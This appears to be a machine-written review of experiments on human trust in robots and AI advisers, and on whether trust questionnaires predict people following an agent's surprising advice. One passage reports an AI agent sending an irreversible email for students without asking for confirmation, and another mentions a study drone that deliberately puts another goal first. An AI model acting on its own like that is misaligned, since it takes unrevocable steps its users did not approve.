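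People who had seen the robot fail rated it as less trustworthy, but they did what it asked about as often as the others. Washburn and colleagues report that 27 of the 40 participants poured the orange juice. The similar compliance rates in the two groups suggest that lowering trust didn't lower acceptance. But with roughly 20 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference in compliance only if it was about 40 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a fairly large effect of trust. People's willingness did depend on the request, including whether its effects could be undone.

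The home robot experiment shows that people will accept bad requests from a robot they rate poorly. But the robot never made an odd request that was good for the friend, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted those more readily. A test that uses only correct surprises has the opposite gap, since it includes no bad ones.

People can rate one kind of agent higher but be more likely to follow another. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people rated humanlike AI agents better but were more likely to obey agents that sounded robotic.

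### Random advice about a drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the recommendations unreliable. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol and shown for 650 milliseconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they were right. The researchers ran the task with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 people online.

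People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed with them, but when it disagreed, they reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% of the time online. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. *Study* (2024), UC Merced's announcement, rounds this to a fall from about 70% to about 50%. But the robot disagreed in only half of the trials, so the laboratory participants would have been right about 63% of the time across all trials.

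Because the disagreements were random, some were correct, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of discrimination. Every reversal changes either a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. In the laboratory, people reversed their answers in 58.3% of disagreements, and the fall in accuracy means that changes from right to wrong exceeded changes from wrong to right by 18.3 points. People therefore changed a right answer to a wrong one in 38.3% of disagreements and a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0%. If their first answers were right in 72.1% of these trials and wrong in 27.9%, they accepted about 53% of the faulty disagreements and 72% of the correct ones. That gives a D of about 19 points, well above Asha's but less than half of Tom's.

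By the same calculation, participants in the online experiment reversed their answers in 70% of faulty disagreements and 62% of correct ones, a D of about −8 points. This conflicts with the statistical models of Holbrook and colleagues, who report that people in both experiments were less likely to reverse when their first answer had been right. It is therefore hard to say whether the online participants distinguished correct disagreements from faulty ones at all.

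The robot's advice contained no information, so any success in telling good advice from bad must have come from the participants. In the laboratory, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for people who gave way. To some extent, they knew when they had been guessing. Researchers who don't record people's confidence in their own answers may mistake this self-knowledge for insight into the agent.

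### When people don't follow

People do not always do what a robot suggests, though the evacuation and drone-strike results can give that impression. In a study by Washburn and colleagues, students in a university library followed a robot that a researcher was secretly steering and delivered packages at its stops. On one route, the robot stopped in front of an emergency exit and waited for a minute, but nobody opened the door. When it nudged the door instead, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning.

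But the robot only stopped and made a sound, without asking anyone to open the door, and the students didn't know what they were meant to do. "An Amazon delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door," one of them said. Whether people understood the request also made a large difference at another stop, outside a common room that might have been private. When the packages had no label, only two of 11 people on their own went in to deliver them, and the rest left them on the floor outside. When the packages had a label, five of seven people on their own went in. Groups of friends went in every time, with or without a label, though there were only seven groups. The robot was the same throughout, so differences in trust between robots can't explain this.

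In a study by Booth, a robot asked people to let it into a student dormitory. ISPR's *Study: Do humans trust robots too much?* reports that people on their own let it in 19% of the time and groups 71% of the time. Wagner adds that the students had recently been warned about security and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot was carrying cookies, which gave it an excuse to come in, 80% opened the door.

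In *Red or Blue Door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual reality maze with an autonomous drone and chose in each room whether to take its advice. The researchers wanted to know how trust and compliance change after the drone makes an error or deliberately puts another goal first. So few people complied that the researchers couldn't carry out their planned analyses.

If almost everyone accepts or almost everyone refuses, there is very little variation for a trust score to predict, so a correlation near zero doesn't show whether trust matters. Experimenters can avoid this by piloting the task and adjusting it until roughly half of the participants accept. They might make the alternative easier to see if everybody follows the agent, or make people less sure of their own answer if nobody does.

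### Following without trusting

To find people who follow an agent they don't trust, an experimenter has to measure both trust and following in the same person. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) did this with online mazes in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. Participants chose whether to have a robot guide them through a maze, and after completing it, they chose again for a second maze. In one experiment, they earned a bonus of up to $1 for exiting quickly. In the other, they had to act as they would in a real emergency where they would survive only if they left the building within 60 seconds.

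In each experiment, 60 people had a robot that failed in the first maze, either by wandering or by stopping somewhere with no exit in sight. The counts below show how many of them chose the same robot again, and are totals from the paper's summary of participants' comments. "No trust reported" includes people who ticked "Trust was not involved in my decision".

| Experiment | Trust reported: used the robot again | No trust reported: used the robot again |
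|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 22 of 24 (92%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Imagined emergency | 21 of 22 (95%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |

Trust correlated with use in both experiments, and people who reported trust nearly always used the robot. Almost all the mismatches were people who reported no trust but used the robot anyway. Over half of those who reported no trust did this in the bonus experiment, and about a quarter did in the emergency experiment. Across all the robots, the correlation between trust and use in the second maze was 0.42 with the bonus and 0.75 in the emergency.

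These numbers probably overstate how well the trust question predicts behaviour, because people answered it after using or refusing the robot. People were also choosing whether to have a guide at all, which involves broader dependence than accepting one surprising route. Still, the table illustrates how the same question can predict behaviour well in one setting and rather poorly in another.

Curiosity was the reason that 12 of the 20 people in the bonus experiment and eight of the ten in the emergency followed the robot without trusting it. Several others thought that even a poor robot would do better than they would alone. People in the bonus experiment could lose at most a dollar by acting on their curiosity, and Robinette and colleagues concluded that small bonuses may be a bad way to create risk in trust research. It's a little strange that an imaginary emergency worked better than real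 money, but participants' comments suggest that they took it seriously. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the robot's appearance, so risk may not explain the whole difference in results.

#### Authority

Staff at the Georgia Tech Research Institute suggested that the evacuation robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Karli, Cao and Huang (2023), in *What If It Is Wrong*, tested authority more directly by having people cook with a robot arm on a pretend stove. Some people worked with a "supervisor" robot that gave step-by-step instructions, and others with a "subordinate" that waited for them to ask for each ingredient. Once in each recipe, the robot handed over the wrong item, such as a mushroom instead of sausage.

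People used the wrong ingredient in nine of 30 trials with the supervisor and in none of 35 with the subordinate. Eight of the nine cases came in the first recipe. After that recipe, the average trust score was 63 out of 100 for the supervisor and 58 for the subordinate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Authority seems to have raised acceptance without raising trust, but with only 33 people in the analysis, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference in trust. The difference in acceptance may also partly reflect who noticed the mistake. People with the subordinate robot had just asked for sausage out loud, which would make a mushroom hard to overlook, and four of the nine people who used the wrong ingredient hadn't noticed it was wrong. The other five are better evidence, because they pointed out the error and still put the wrong ingredient in the pot.

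#### The experimenter in the background

Participants may also trust the researchers to have made everything safe. In a later paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues examined what the 40 lunch guests had written about the robot's requests. Twenty-six described following instructions as if on autopilot, eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and six expressed regret. More than eight may have complied because it was an experiment, since the researchers didn't ask about this directly.

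Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and a few mentioned Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Salem and colleagues think the Milgram references suggest that people may have given the robot some authority. Washburn and colleagues, describing the same experiment, write that no one cited the robot's authority as a reason. Both could be right, since the authority may have belonged to the people running the study.

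The evacuation experiment has the same problem. Its researchers considered that people may have known there was no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the study. Wagner's slides mention low realism scores. Washburn and colleagues propose another mechanism, the "foot in the door": people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, and volunteering for a robot study is a small request.

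Booth's dormitory study helps test these explanations because the students didn't know about the experiment. Only 19% of people on their own let the robot in, which fits the idea that knowing about a study raises compliance, but this is weak support because the request was very different from those in the other studies. An experimenter in the background also can't fully explain compliance, since Wagner reports that 15 of the students said afterwards that they had considered the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those 15 had let it in.

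#### Asking "Why did you comply?"

After the evacuation, researchers asked people whether their decision to follow the robot showed that they trusted it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, worried that this was a leading question and hid other reasons for following the robot. They described or showed people a robot making a request and asked what they would do and why, without mentioning trust.

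The studies used three requests from a robot. In *Fire*, the robot tells the person to follow it to the assembly point while an alarm sounds. In *ID*, it asks the person to put a driving licence or other identification on its back. In *Cable*, it says that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug that robot's internet cable. In one study, 46 people at a university watched videos of a TurtleBot, a small box on wheels, and a TIAGo, which has a roughly human upper body. In another, 50 people answered questions online, first about the robot alone and then imagining that a specialist, such as a fire marshal, had sent it.

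| Request | TurtleBot, video | TIAGo, video | Online, robot alone | Online, sent by a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| ID | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

The percentages are the share of people who said they would comply. The request mattered far more than the robot. TIAGo's rate ranged from 25% to 93% across requests, while the two robots were never more than 22 points apart on the same request. Neither robot was consistently preferred. People found TIAGo's size and broad shoulders reassuring in a fire, but some preferred the "cute" TurtleBot when handing over their ID. A general rating of how much someone trusts TIAGo could hardly predict their answers to all three requests.

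People often said they followed the robot in the fire because they had no alternative. "My only option is to follow," one wrote. Others invented a role for the robot, such as checking that visitors belonged in the office. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspect that some did this to justify a choice they had already made. A few compared it with robots from films. One said they were ready to listen because the robot's entrance reminded them of the little robots in *Star Wars*.

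Weerawardhana and colleagues use Lee and See's account to argue that following an agent shows trust only if people feel both at risk and free to choose. The fire is risky, but people may feel they have no choice. With the cable, they are free to refuse but don't see much danger. Only the ID request involves both risk and choice, and it had the lowest compliance in every comparison.

That argument is persuasive, but people were answering about imagined situations, and they are often wrong about what they would do. The cable request got 66% to 88% agreement from people who watched a video at a university and 32% from people online, which shows how much such answers can depend on who gives them and how the researchers ask. The reasons are worth testing, but the percentages don't measure how often people would really comply.

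#### Time pressure

The effect of time pressure is harder to judge. In the smoke-filled corridor, everyone followed the robot, regardless of how it had performed before. In the online emergency, which had a countdown, people who had seen the robot fail abandoned it about half the time, possibly because they were given a simple choice before the countdown started and had read that about half of people survived without a robot. In the corridor, most people didn't notice the other way out. Time pressure may make people follow a robot mainly by stopping them from looking for an alternative. If so, an experimenter can remove much of its effect by pointing out the alternative beforehand.

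### Was following the robot a kind of trust?

Someone who believes that trust drives acceptance could reasonably answer much of this by saying that the people who followed the agent may have trusted it, and that the questionnaire may have measured the wrong thing.

A person who would follow the robot out of the fire because it probably belongs to the building expects it to help them reach safety when they are uncertain and have a lot to lose. This is almost exactly Lee and See's definition of trust. The expectation rests on the robot's apparent *purpose*, so a question about its reliability would not measure it. Nor would that question measure why some people thought a poor guide was better than none. Someone who gives the robot a 40% chance of finding the exit, and themselves 20%, can rate it as unreliable and still sensibly follow it.

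Holbrook and colleagues provide the best data for this reply. They asked people how intelligent the robot seemed, partly to test whether the reversals came from trust in its competence or from deference and conformity. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their judgements more often when it disagreed. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 out of 5, against 2.85), and those who saw a bigger gap reversed their judgements more often.

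However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so deferring to the robot may have raised them. Holbrook and colleagues also acknowledge that other motives to conform may have worked alongside trust. The robot thanked people who changed their minds and told those who didn't that it hoped they were right, which is a fair amount of social pressure. Even if trust did cause the reversals, the robot's advice was random, so trust made people more likely to accept it without helping them tell when the robot was right to disagree.

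The reply works less well for the other cases. The 20 people in the maze experiments who followed the robot out of curiosity didn't need to expect it to help them. Neither did the five cooks who had spotted the wrong ingredient, or the 13 students who opened the door to a robot they thought might have a bomb. One participant in the maze reported trusting the programmers but not the robot, and that trust would presumably disappear if no laboratory were involved.

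The reply also becomes circular if every act of following counts as some kind of trust. To avoid this, supporters have to say which kind of trust they mean, and measure it, before the agent makes its unexpected recommendation.

This can be done with a modest change to the evacuation. Before the alarm, the experimenter would ask people what they think the robot is for, how likely it is to know the way out, how likely they are to find the way themselves, and how much they trust the researchers to keep them safe. Everyone would see the marked exit on the way in. The robot would then point half of them to a real exit that looks unlikely and half to a dead end that looks just as unlikely. If answers about the robot predict who follows it and the usual trust score doesn't, the usual score misses some of the beliefs that lead people to follow. If only the question about the researchers predicts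 it, people followed the robot because they trusted the researchers.

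## Measuring trust by questionnaire

A driver who gives a route planner 5 out of 7 for trust might be thinking of its maps, the company behind it, the trip they just finished or machines in general. To know what the score could predict, a researcher has to know which questions the driver answered, when they answered them and what they were rating.

### What goes into the score

The most popular trust questionnaire, often called the Jian scale, is a list of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers traditionally subtract each unfavourable answer from 8, so that higher numbers always mean more trust, and then average all 12.

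That average can give the same score to people with different opinions. Suppose one driver thinks the planner is excellent but suspects it of sending them down side roads to relieve the motorway, so their favourable answers average 6 and their unfavourable answers average 5. Another driver thinks it is mediocre but honest, and their answers average 4 and 2.2. Both drivers score 4.75. If the planner then recommends the farm lanes, the first driver's suspicion might matter a lot, but a researcher couldn't detect it from the score.

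Other questionnaires are shorter or more specific. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) introduced one for people who have just read health advice from an AI.

| Instrument | Example | Answers | What the person rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale (12 items) | "The system is reliable" | 1–7 | One system, in general |
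| Single rating | How much do you trust the agent? | Often 0–100 | Whatever the question names |
| Disposition inventory (3–6 items) | "My tendency to trust machines is high" | 1–7 | Machines in general |
| Ability-benevolence-integrity inventory (21 items in one version) | "The robot is concerned about my welfare" | 1–7 | The agent's qualities |
| TAIGHA (10 items) | "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" | 1–5 | One piece of advice |

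The instruments measure different parts of Lee and See's sequence, which runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to behaviour. Statements about a robot's ability or values measure beliefs, and a question about how much someone trusts the robot measures attitude. TAIGHA comes close to measuring intention, because its developers started from a definition of trust as "willingness to follow health advice from an AI". They chose this definition because, they argue, most scales measure how trustworthy people think a system is, and people may follow advice from a system they consider untrustworthy.

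Questions that closely describe a behaviour should predict it better, but that doesn't necessarily make them better measures of trust. Answers to "Would you take the farm lanes if the planner recommended them?" would probably predict acceptance better than any trust scale, but would show almost nothing about whether trust was the reason.

### The evidence behind the scales

When the Jian scale came out, there was little evidence that it worked. The original article meets six of the 13 guidelines used in George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales. The article doesn't define trust or report any test of the scale's reliability or validity. The scale's developers had asked people about single words, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the finished statements.

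Other researchers have since tested them. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had people read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a medical app, that performed well or badly. Scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the versions that performed well. People with higher scores were also more likely to say they would follow the system. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone did, and the kitchen game showed that what people intend to do can differ greatly from what they do.

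Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of AI behaving well or badly. In one video, a chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Ratings on the questionnaire's favourable items averaged 2.00 for this chatbot and 4.57 for one that got its facts right.

These results show that the Jian scale can distinguish good agents from terrible ones. A test of prediction requires it to detect differences in trust between people who have all used the same agent. This is harder, and a scale that distinguishes agents very well could still do it poorly.

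#### One score or two?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because they found an almost perfect negative correlation between them (about −0.95). Scharowski and colleagues tested this with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether people's answers group together in the way that the scoring assumes. A single score fitted the answers badly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on every measure. On one index, where good values are below 0.06, the value was 0.157 for the single score and 0.103 for the separate scores. Scharowski and colleagues therefore strongly recommend averaging the seven favourable and five unfavourable items separately, without reverse-scoring any.

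McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items, but they are less sure what this means. People may just answer negatively worded statements differently, and the 12 items were consistent enough for the researchers to keep using one score. Experimenters who want to predict acceptance can easily report both the single score and the two separate scores. But they should choose the main measure in advance, or they may pick whichever happened to predict best.

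#### Other faults of the Jian scale

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the survey is biased towards favourable ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. This is a serious problem for measuring how much people trust an agent, because an average of 5 out of 7 may be partly due to the bias. It matters less for predicting acceptance, because adding half a point to everyone's score wouldn't change the correlation between trust and acceptance. The bias would be a bigger problem for prediction if it pushed many scores close to the maximum, where people with different levels of trust would get nearly the same score.

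Some items also fit badly. Agreeing with "I am familiar with the system" counts towards trust, although a driver can be very familiar with a planner they distrust. Kopka and colleagues doubt that people can meaningfully say whether a source of AI health advice "behaves in an underhanded manner". But that item is fairly reasonable for a route planner that may have been built to spread traffic across the county.

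Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword scale items to suit their own agent, and few retest the scale afterwards. Researchers also cannot assume that two trust scales are interchangeable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compares the Jian scale with one based on Lee and See's account and finds that they measure different things, so one might predict acceptance even if the other does not.

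#### Is one question enough?

Many researchers write their own questions instead of using existing scales, a habit that Kohn and colleagues (2021) call troubling in their review of trust measures. But this may do little harm when the question asks only for an overall rating. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, asked people how much they trusted an agent from 0 to 100. They then repeated part of the study with both this question and the Jian scale, and the two scores correlated at 0.84.

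A single answer is noisier than an average of 12, but probably not by enough to ruin a test. Suppose both measures capture the same attitude and differ only in random noise, and the Jian scale has a reliability of 0.94, as in McGrath and colleagues' first study. The correlation of 0.84 between the measures then implies a reliability of about 0.84² / 0.94 = 0.75 for the single rating. Random noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, so a true correlation of 0.40 with acceptance would appear as about 0.39 with the Jian scale and 0.35 with the single rating.

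*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compares a single question with two longer questionnaires in a scenario where a robot assesses possible COVID-19 patients. The single question detected changes in trust about as well as the questionnaires, at least when the robot did something that clearly damaged trust. But it can't separate trust from distrust, or show whether a driver doubts the planner's maps or its motives.

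McGrath and colleagues propose a three-item version of the Jian scale as a compromise. The items cover how confident people are in the AI, how reliable they find it and whether they can trust it. None is about honesty or fairness, but the short version still detected when an AI had behaved unfairly.

#### Disposition inventories

McGrath and colleagues used two disposition inventories, one about trusting machines and one about trusting people ("My tendency to trust others is high"). Readiness to trust machines was fairly consistently related to trust in the particular AI, especially when the AI performed well, but readiness to trust people mostly was not. A general personality questionnaire may therefore be a poor substitute for one about trusting machines.

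Rieger and colleagues measured disposition only at the end of the study, when an agent's mistake could already have lowered people's trust in technology generally. But disposition scores didn't differ significantly between groups that had seen the agent make an obvious mistake and groups that hadn't, which suggests that these scores are fairly stable.

A good part of what looks like trust in one agent can come from a person's general readiness to trust technology. In Kopka and colleagues' study, this readiness correlated at 0.53 with trust in a single piece of advice, so the two measures shared about 28% of their variation.

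#### TAIGHA

AI wrote both TAIGHA's items and the advice that people rated with them. GPT-4.1 produced 60 candidate items, and software removed those that were too similar or didn't group reliably, leaving 28. Kopka and colleagues used ratings from ten experts to cut these to ten items, half about trust and half about distrust, and then had 30 other people check that the items were clear.

In the main study, 385 people in the UK read about someone's symptoms and decided whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor in the next few days or wait. They then saw an AI's advice, decided again and filled in the TAIGHA questionnaire. Their TAIGHA trust scores correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the Jian scale. The TAIGHA scores also correlated more strongly than the Jian scores with whether people had switched to the AI's advice.

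The five trust items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha shows how consistently people answer a set of items. For k items that correlate with each other at r on average, it is roughly

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

TAIGHA's trust items correlate at 0.75 on average, which gives an internal consistency of 3.75 / 4 = 0.94. People answered very consistently, partly because the items are so alike. Someone who feels comfortable about following the advice will probably also "feel positive about relying on" it. Kopka and colleagues accept that the scale is narrow. A four-item version correlates at 0.96 with the full one, so researchers lose little by using it.

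### When to ask

In most studies, people rate their trust at the end, as Kopka and colleagues' participants did with TAIGHA. This is convenient, but by then people know what they decided and often how it turned out.

In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two studies in which people searched a series of simulated buildings with a robot. The robot entered each building first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. The gear slowed people down, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal. The robot's advice followed a fixed script, so people who worked with the same version of the robot got the same good and bad recommendations.

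Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on items that Gurney and colleagues had adapted from a questionnaire about company managers. Some items needed little change, but others made no sense for a robot. For example, the researchers dropped the statement that management "will go out of its way to help me", because this robot couldn't do that. They acknowledge that a questionnaire altered in this way needs to be validated again.

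People who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers controlled for which version they had and how often they followed it. On the seven-point scale, each extra correct choice was associated with a rating 0.13 points higher in the first study (24 choices per person) and 0.10 points higher in the second (45 choices per person). The results for ability and integrity were weaker and differed between the studies.

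Gurney and colleagues interpret this as a bias: people who did well felt good, and gave the robot some of the credit. But their figures for the second study suggest a more specific explanation. The regression coefficients were 4.52 for the share of choices that were correct and −5.21 for the share of recommendations the person followed. Accepting a correct recommendation raises both shares by 1/45, so the effects almost cancel out. Accepting a faulty one raises the share followed but lowers the share correct, so it goes with a rating (4.52 + 5.21) / 45 = 0.22 points lower. The low ratings therefore came mainly from people who had acted on the robot's bad advice, and it seems reasonable to think less kindly of a robot after it gets you killed. (In the first study, accepting good advice also went with slightly higher ratings.)

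On either explanation, the score partly reflects what people did with the advice. This is a particular problem in studies of discrimination, because people who accept good surprises and reject bad ones will tend to rate the agent well afterwards. Trust scores taken at the end could then seem to predict discrimination even if scores taken at the start would not have.

Asking beforehand avoids this problem but creates others. People who have never used the agent can only go on its reputation and their disposition to trust, so it's better to let them see a few ordinary recommendations first. The questions may also change what people do. McGrath and colleagues warn that a 12-item questionnaire interrupts people and may influence how they treat the AI, and a driver who has just declared their trust in the planner might feel obliged to follow it. To check for this, an experimenter can give the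 questionnaire to a random half of the drivers before the unexpected recommendation and compare how often each half accepts it.

The third option is to ask after every recommendation. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a memory test in which 75 people chose which of two images they had seen before, got a recommendation from an automated aid and chose again. They rated their trust after each of 40 trials. This gives a much fuller record than one rating at the end. Each rating also comes before the next recommendation, so it could in principle predict whether the person accepts that recommendation. But the ratings showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. An experimenter who uses the rating from trial 12 to predict behaviour in trial 13 should therefore account for whether trial 12 went well.

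### What to ask about

People may trust the same agent more for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission.

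The average across all five tasks is 3.72, which is fairly close to the scores for four of them but far from the score for the email. An overall rating of OpenClaw would probably have the same problem.

Pochampally and colleagues think trust fell because an email can't be unsent and someone else sees it. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation. But they also rated the email as the least successful task (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the others), so some may have trusted the agent less because they thought it had done that task less well. The students also gave every rating after the task, so the ratings may reflect what had just happened more than what they expected.

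For the route planner, this suggests asking drivers how much they trust it on country roads as well as overall. The experimenter should also ask about motorways and city streets, so that drivers can't guess from the questions which kind of surprise is coming.

A researcher can be even more specific and ask how much people trust the recommendation itself. This will probably predict acceptance best, but it partly measures whether the recommendation looks right. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, all with an AI recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each one, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and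 how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was correct only after rating it.

Incorrect recommendations got trust ratings 0.77 points lower, on average, than correct ones. The fifth case is the most revealing, because the first four recommendations were all correct and nobody had yet seen the AI make a mistake. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 for the fourth recommendation to 3.56 for the fifth. The clinicians' opinion of the AI can hardly have collapsed between one case and the next, so they were probably reacting to the recommendation. (The correct and incorrect recommendations belonged to different patients, so some of the overall difference may come from the cases.)

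Some people accepted recommendations they doubted. Twenty-eight of the 68 clinicians accepted the fifth recommendation, and across all the cases the group accepted half of the incorrect ones.

The clinicians had also rated their general trust in AI before they started, and these scores had no clear relationship with their ratings of individual recommendations. A relationship might have appeared in a simpler analysis, because the statistical model also included how much the clinicians wanted to use AI in their work, which did predict the ratings and may overlap with general trust. Even so, a researcher can't assume that a general trust score and a rating of one recommendation measure the same thing.

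Ratings of a recommendation are an especially problematic measure of trust when the recommendation is meant to be surprising. Suppose one driver thought the farm lanes had a 15% chance of being fastest, and another thought they had a 2% chance. When the planner recommends the lanes, the first driver will probably rate the recommendation higher and be more likely to take it, even if both drivers have the same opinion of the planner. The rating would predict acceptance because it measures how surprised each driver was. To find out whether it also measures trust, the experimenter has to record the drivers' estimates before the recommendation and compare drivers who thought the lanes equally unlikely to be fastest.

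## Testing whether the trust score predicts acceptance

People who report more trust in an automated aid are, on average, only slightly more likely to use it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that recorded both trust and dependence, and found a low average correlation across people. Patton's dissertation, finished the year before, gives the details of a similar review. It covers 14 articles and puts the average correlation at 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in dependence. (The discussion in the same chapter gives 0.13, which makes no practical difference.)

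The individual correlations run from −0.23 to 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The two extremes come from small samples, so they are weak evidence that trust strongly predicts acceptance in some tasks and predicts rejection in others. The highest correlation comes from six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. The lowest comes from 18 people. In samples of 100 or more, the correlations lie between −0.06 and 0.44.

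Dependence is also broader than acceptance, but the link between trust and following advice doesn't seem to be any stronger than the overall average. Ten of the 25 correlations in Patton's table are for compliance, and weighted by sample size they average 0.16. About 70% of that weight comes from one paper by Chien and colleagues, and without it the average is roughly zero.

Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. So if a company improves its route planner and trust scores jump, it should expect a smaller change in how often drivers follow its routes. But this finding compares conditions rather than people. When the planner improves, drivers may trust it more and follow its routes more often, even if those who trust it most are no more likely to follow them than the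 others.

An average over many tasks may still understate the effect of trust in some of them. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that trust affects dependence only when people face an obvious choice and have something at risk. The maze experiments described earlier fit this fairly well, since the correlation between trust and using the robot was 0.42 with a small bonus at stake and 0.75 in an imagined emergency.

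Whether trust predicts acceptance may also depend on the user's expertise. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, trust correlated with compliance among novices but not among certified screeners, and didn't correlate with reliance in either group. But the analysis included only 12 certified screeners, and with so few people a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Trust could matter a good deal to experts, and this experiment would probably have missed it.

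### What a correlation of 0.45 leaves unexplained

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 72 psychology students steer a simulated ship past another vessel in 40 scenarios. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students had eight seconds to decide. Caskade was wrong in four of the 32 scenarios that needed a turn. Students rated their trust in Caskade at the end of the session, and the ratings correlated at 0.45 with how often they had followed its recommendations.

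A correlation of 0.45 means that trust accounts for about 20% of the variation in compliance (0.45 squared is about 0.20). If we pick two students at random, the one with the higher trust rating will also have complied more about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At Patton's average correlation of 0.15, the figure is 55%. The 65% and 55% figures assume that both measures roughly follow normal distributions.

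Or suppose a researcher wants to predict each student's compliance rate, and the rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Guessing the average for every student gives a typical error of 15 points. Using the trust ratings reduces this to about 13.4 points, which is not much help in identifying the students who will ignore the aid.

Some of the unexplained 80% is noise rather than the effect of other motives, because a single rating measures trust imperfectly and a student's compliance rate would differ somewhat in another 40 scenarios.

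The correlation of 0.45 may also be too high. The students had seen a score after every scenario, so their trust ratings could reflect how well following the aid had worked. The same five-item questionnaire asked whether they had followed the aid's advice, which may have encouraged them to give matching answers. The sample for this correlation may also have been smaller than 72. Pharmer and colleagues report that a correlation of 0.36 between trust and total score was not significant, but with 72 people it would have been.

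Among the 56 students in a second experiment, the correlation was 0.59 for those who saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation and 0.67 for those who didn't. Both are much higher than Patton's average, but the students again rated their trust at the end. The first experiment's correlation of 0.45 isn't independent of Patton's average, because that experiment had already appeared in a shorter paper in 2021 and is in Patton's table.

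#### Was "Stay on course!" a correct surprise?

In eight of the 40 scenarios, Caskade told students to stay on course, and it was always right that no collision would follow. In the first experiment, students followed this advice about 75% of the time. Since most scenarios required a turn, the advice could seem to be an unexpected but correct recommendation.

However, we can't tell whether the advice surprised anyone, because the researchers didn't ask students what they would have done without it. Some may have seen that the other ship would pass clear. Rejecting the advice was also not a mistake by every standard. Students who turned anyway took a less efficient route but passed the other ship with about twice as much room (69 pixels, compared with 33).

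The left turns are a better candidate for unexpected recommendations. Before starting, students had learned the rule of turning right to pass behind the other ship. They complied 82% of the time when Caskade correctly recommended a right turn, and 61% of the time when it correctly recommended a left turn, against the rule. In an earlier version of the experiment, where Caskade didn't take the rule into account, students complied with left turns 48% of the time.

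Contradicting the rule lowered acceptance by about 21 points, which suggests that at least some students found the left turns odd. But this is an average over all students, and the published correlations combine left turns with right ones, so neither shows whether students who trusted Caskade more were more likely to turn left.

### Disposition, liking and first choices

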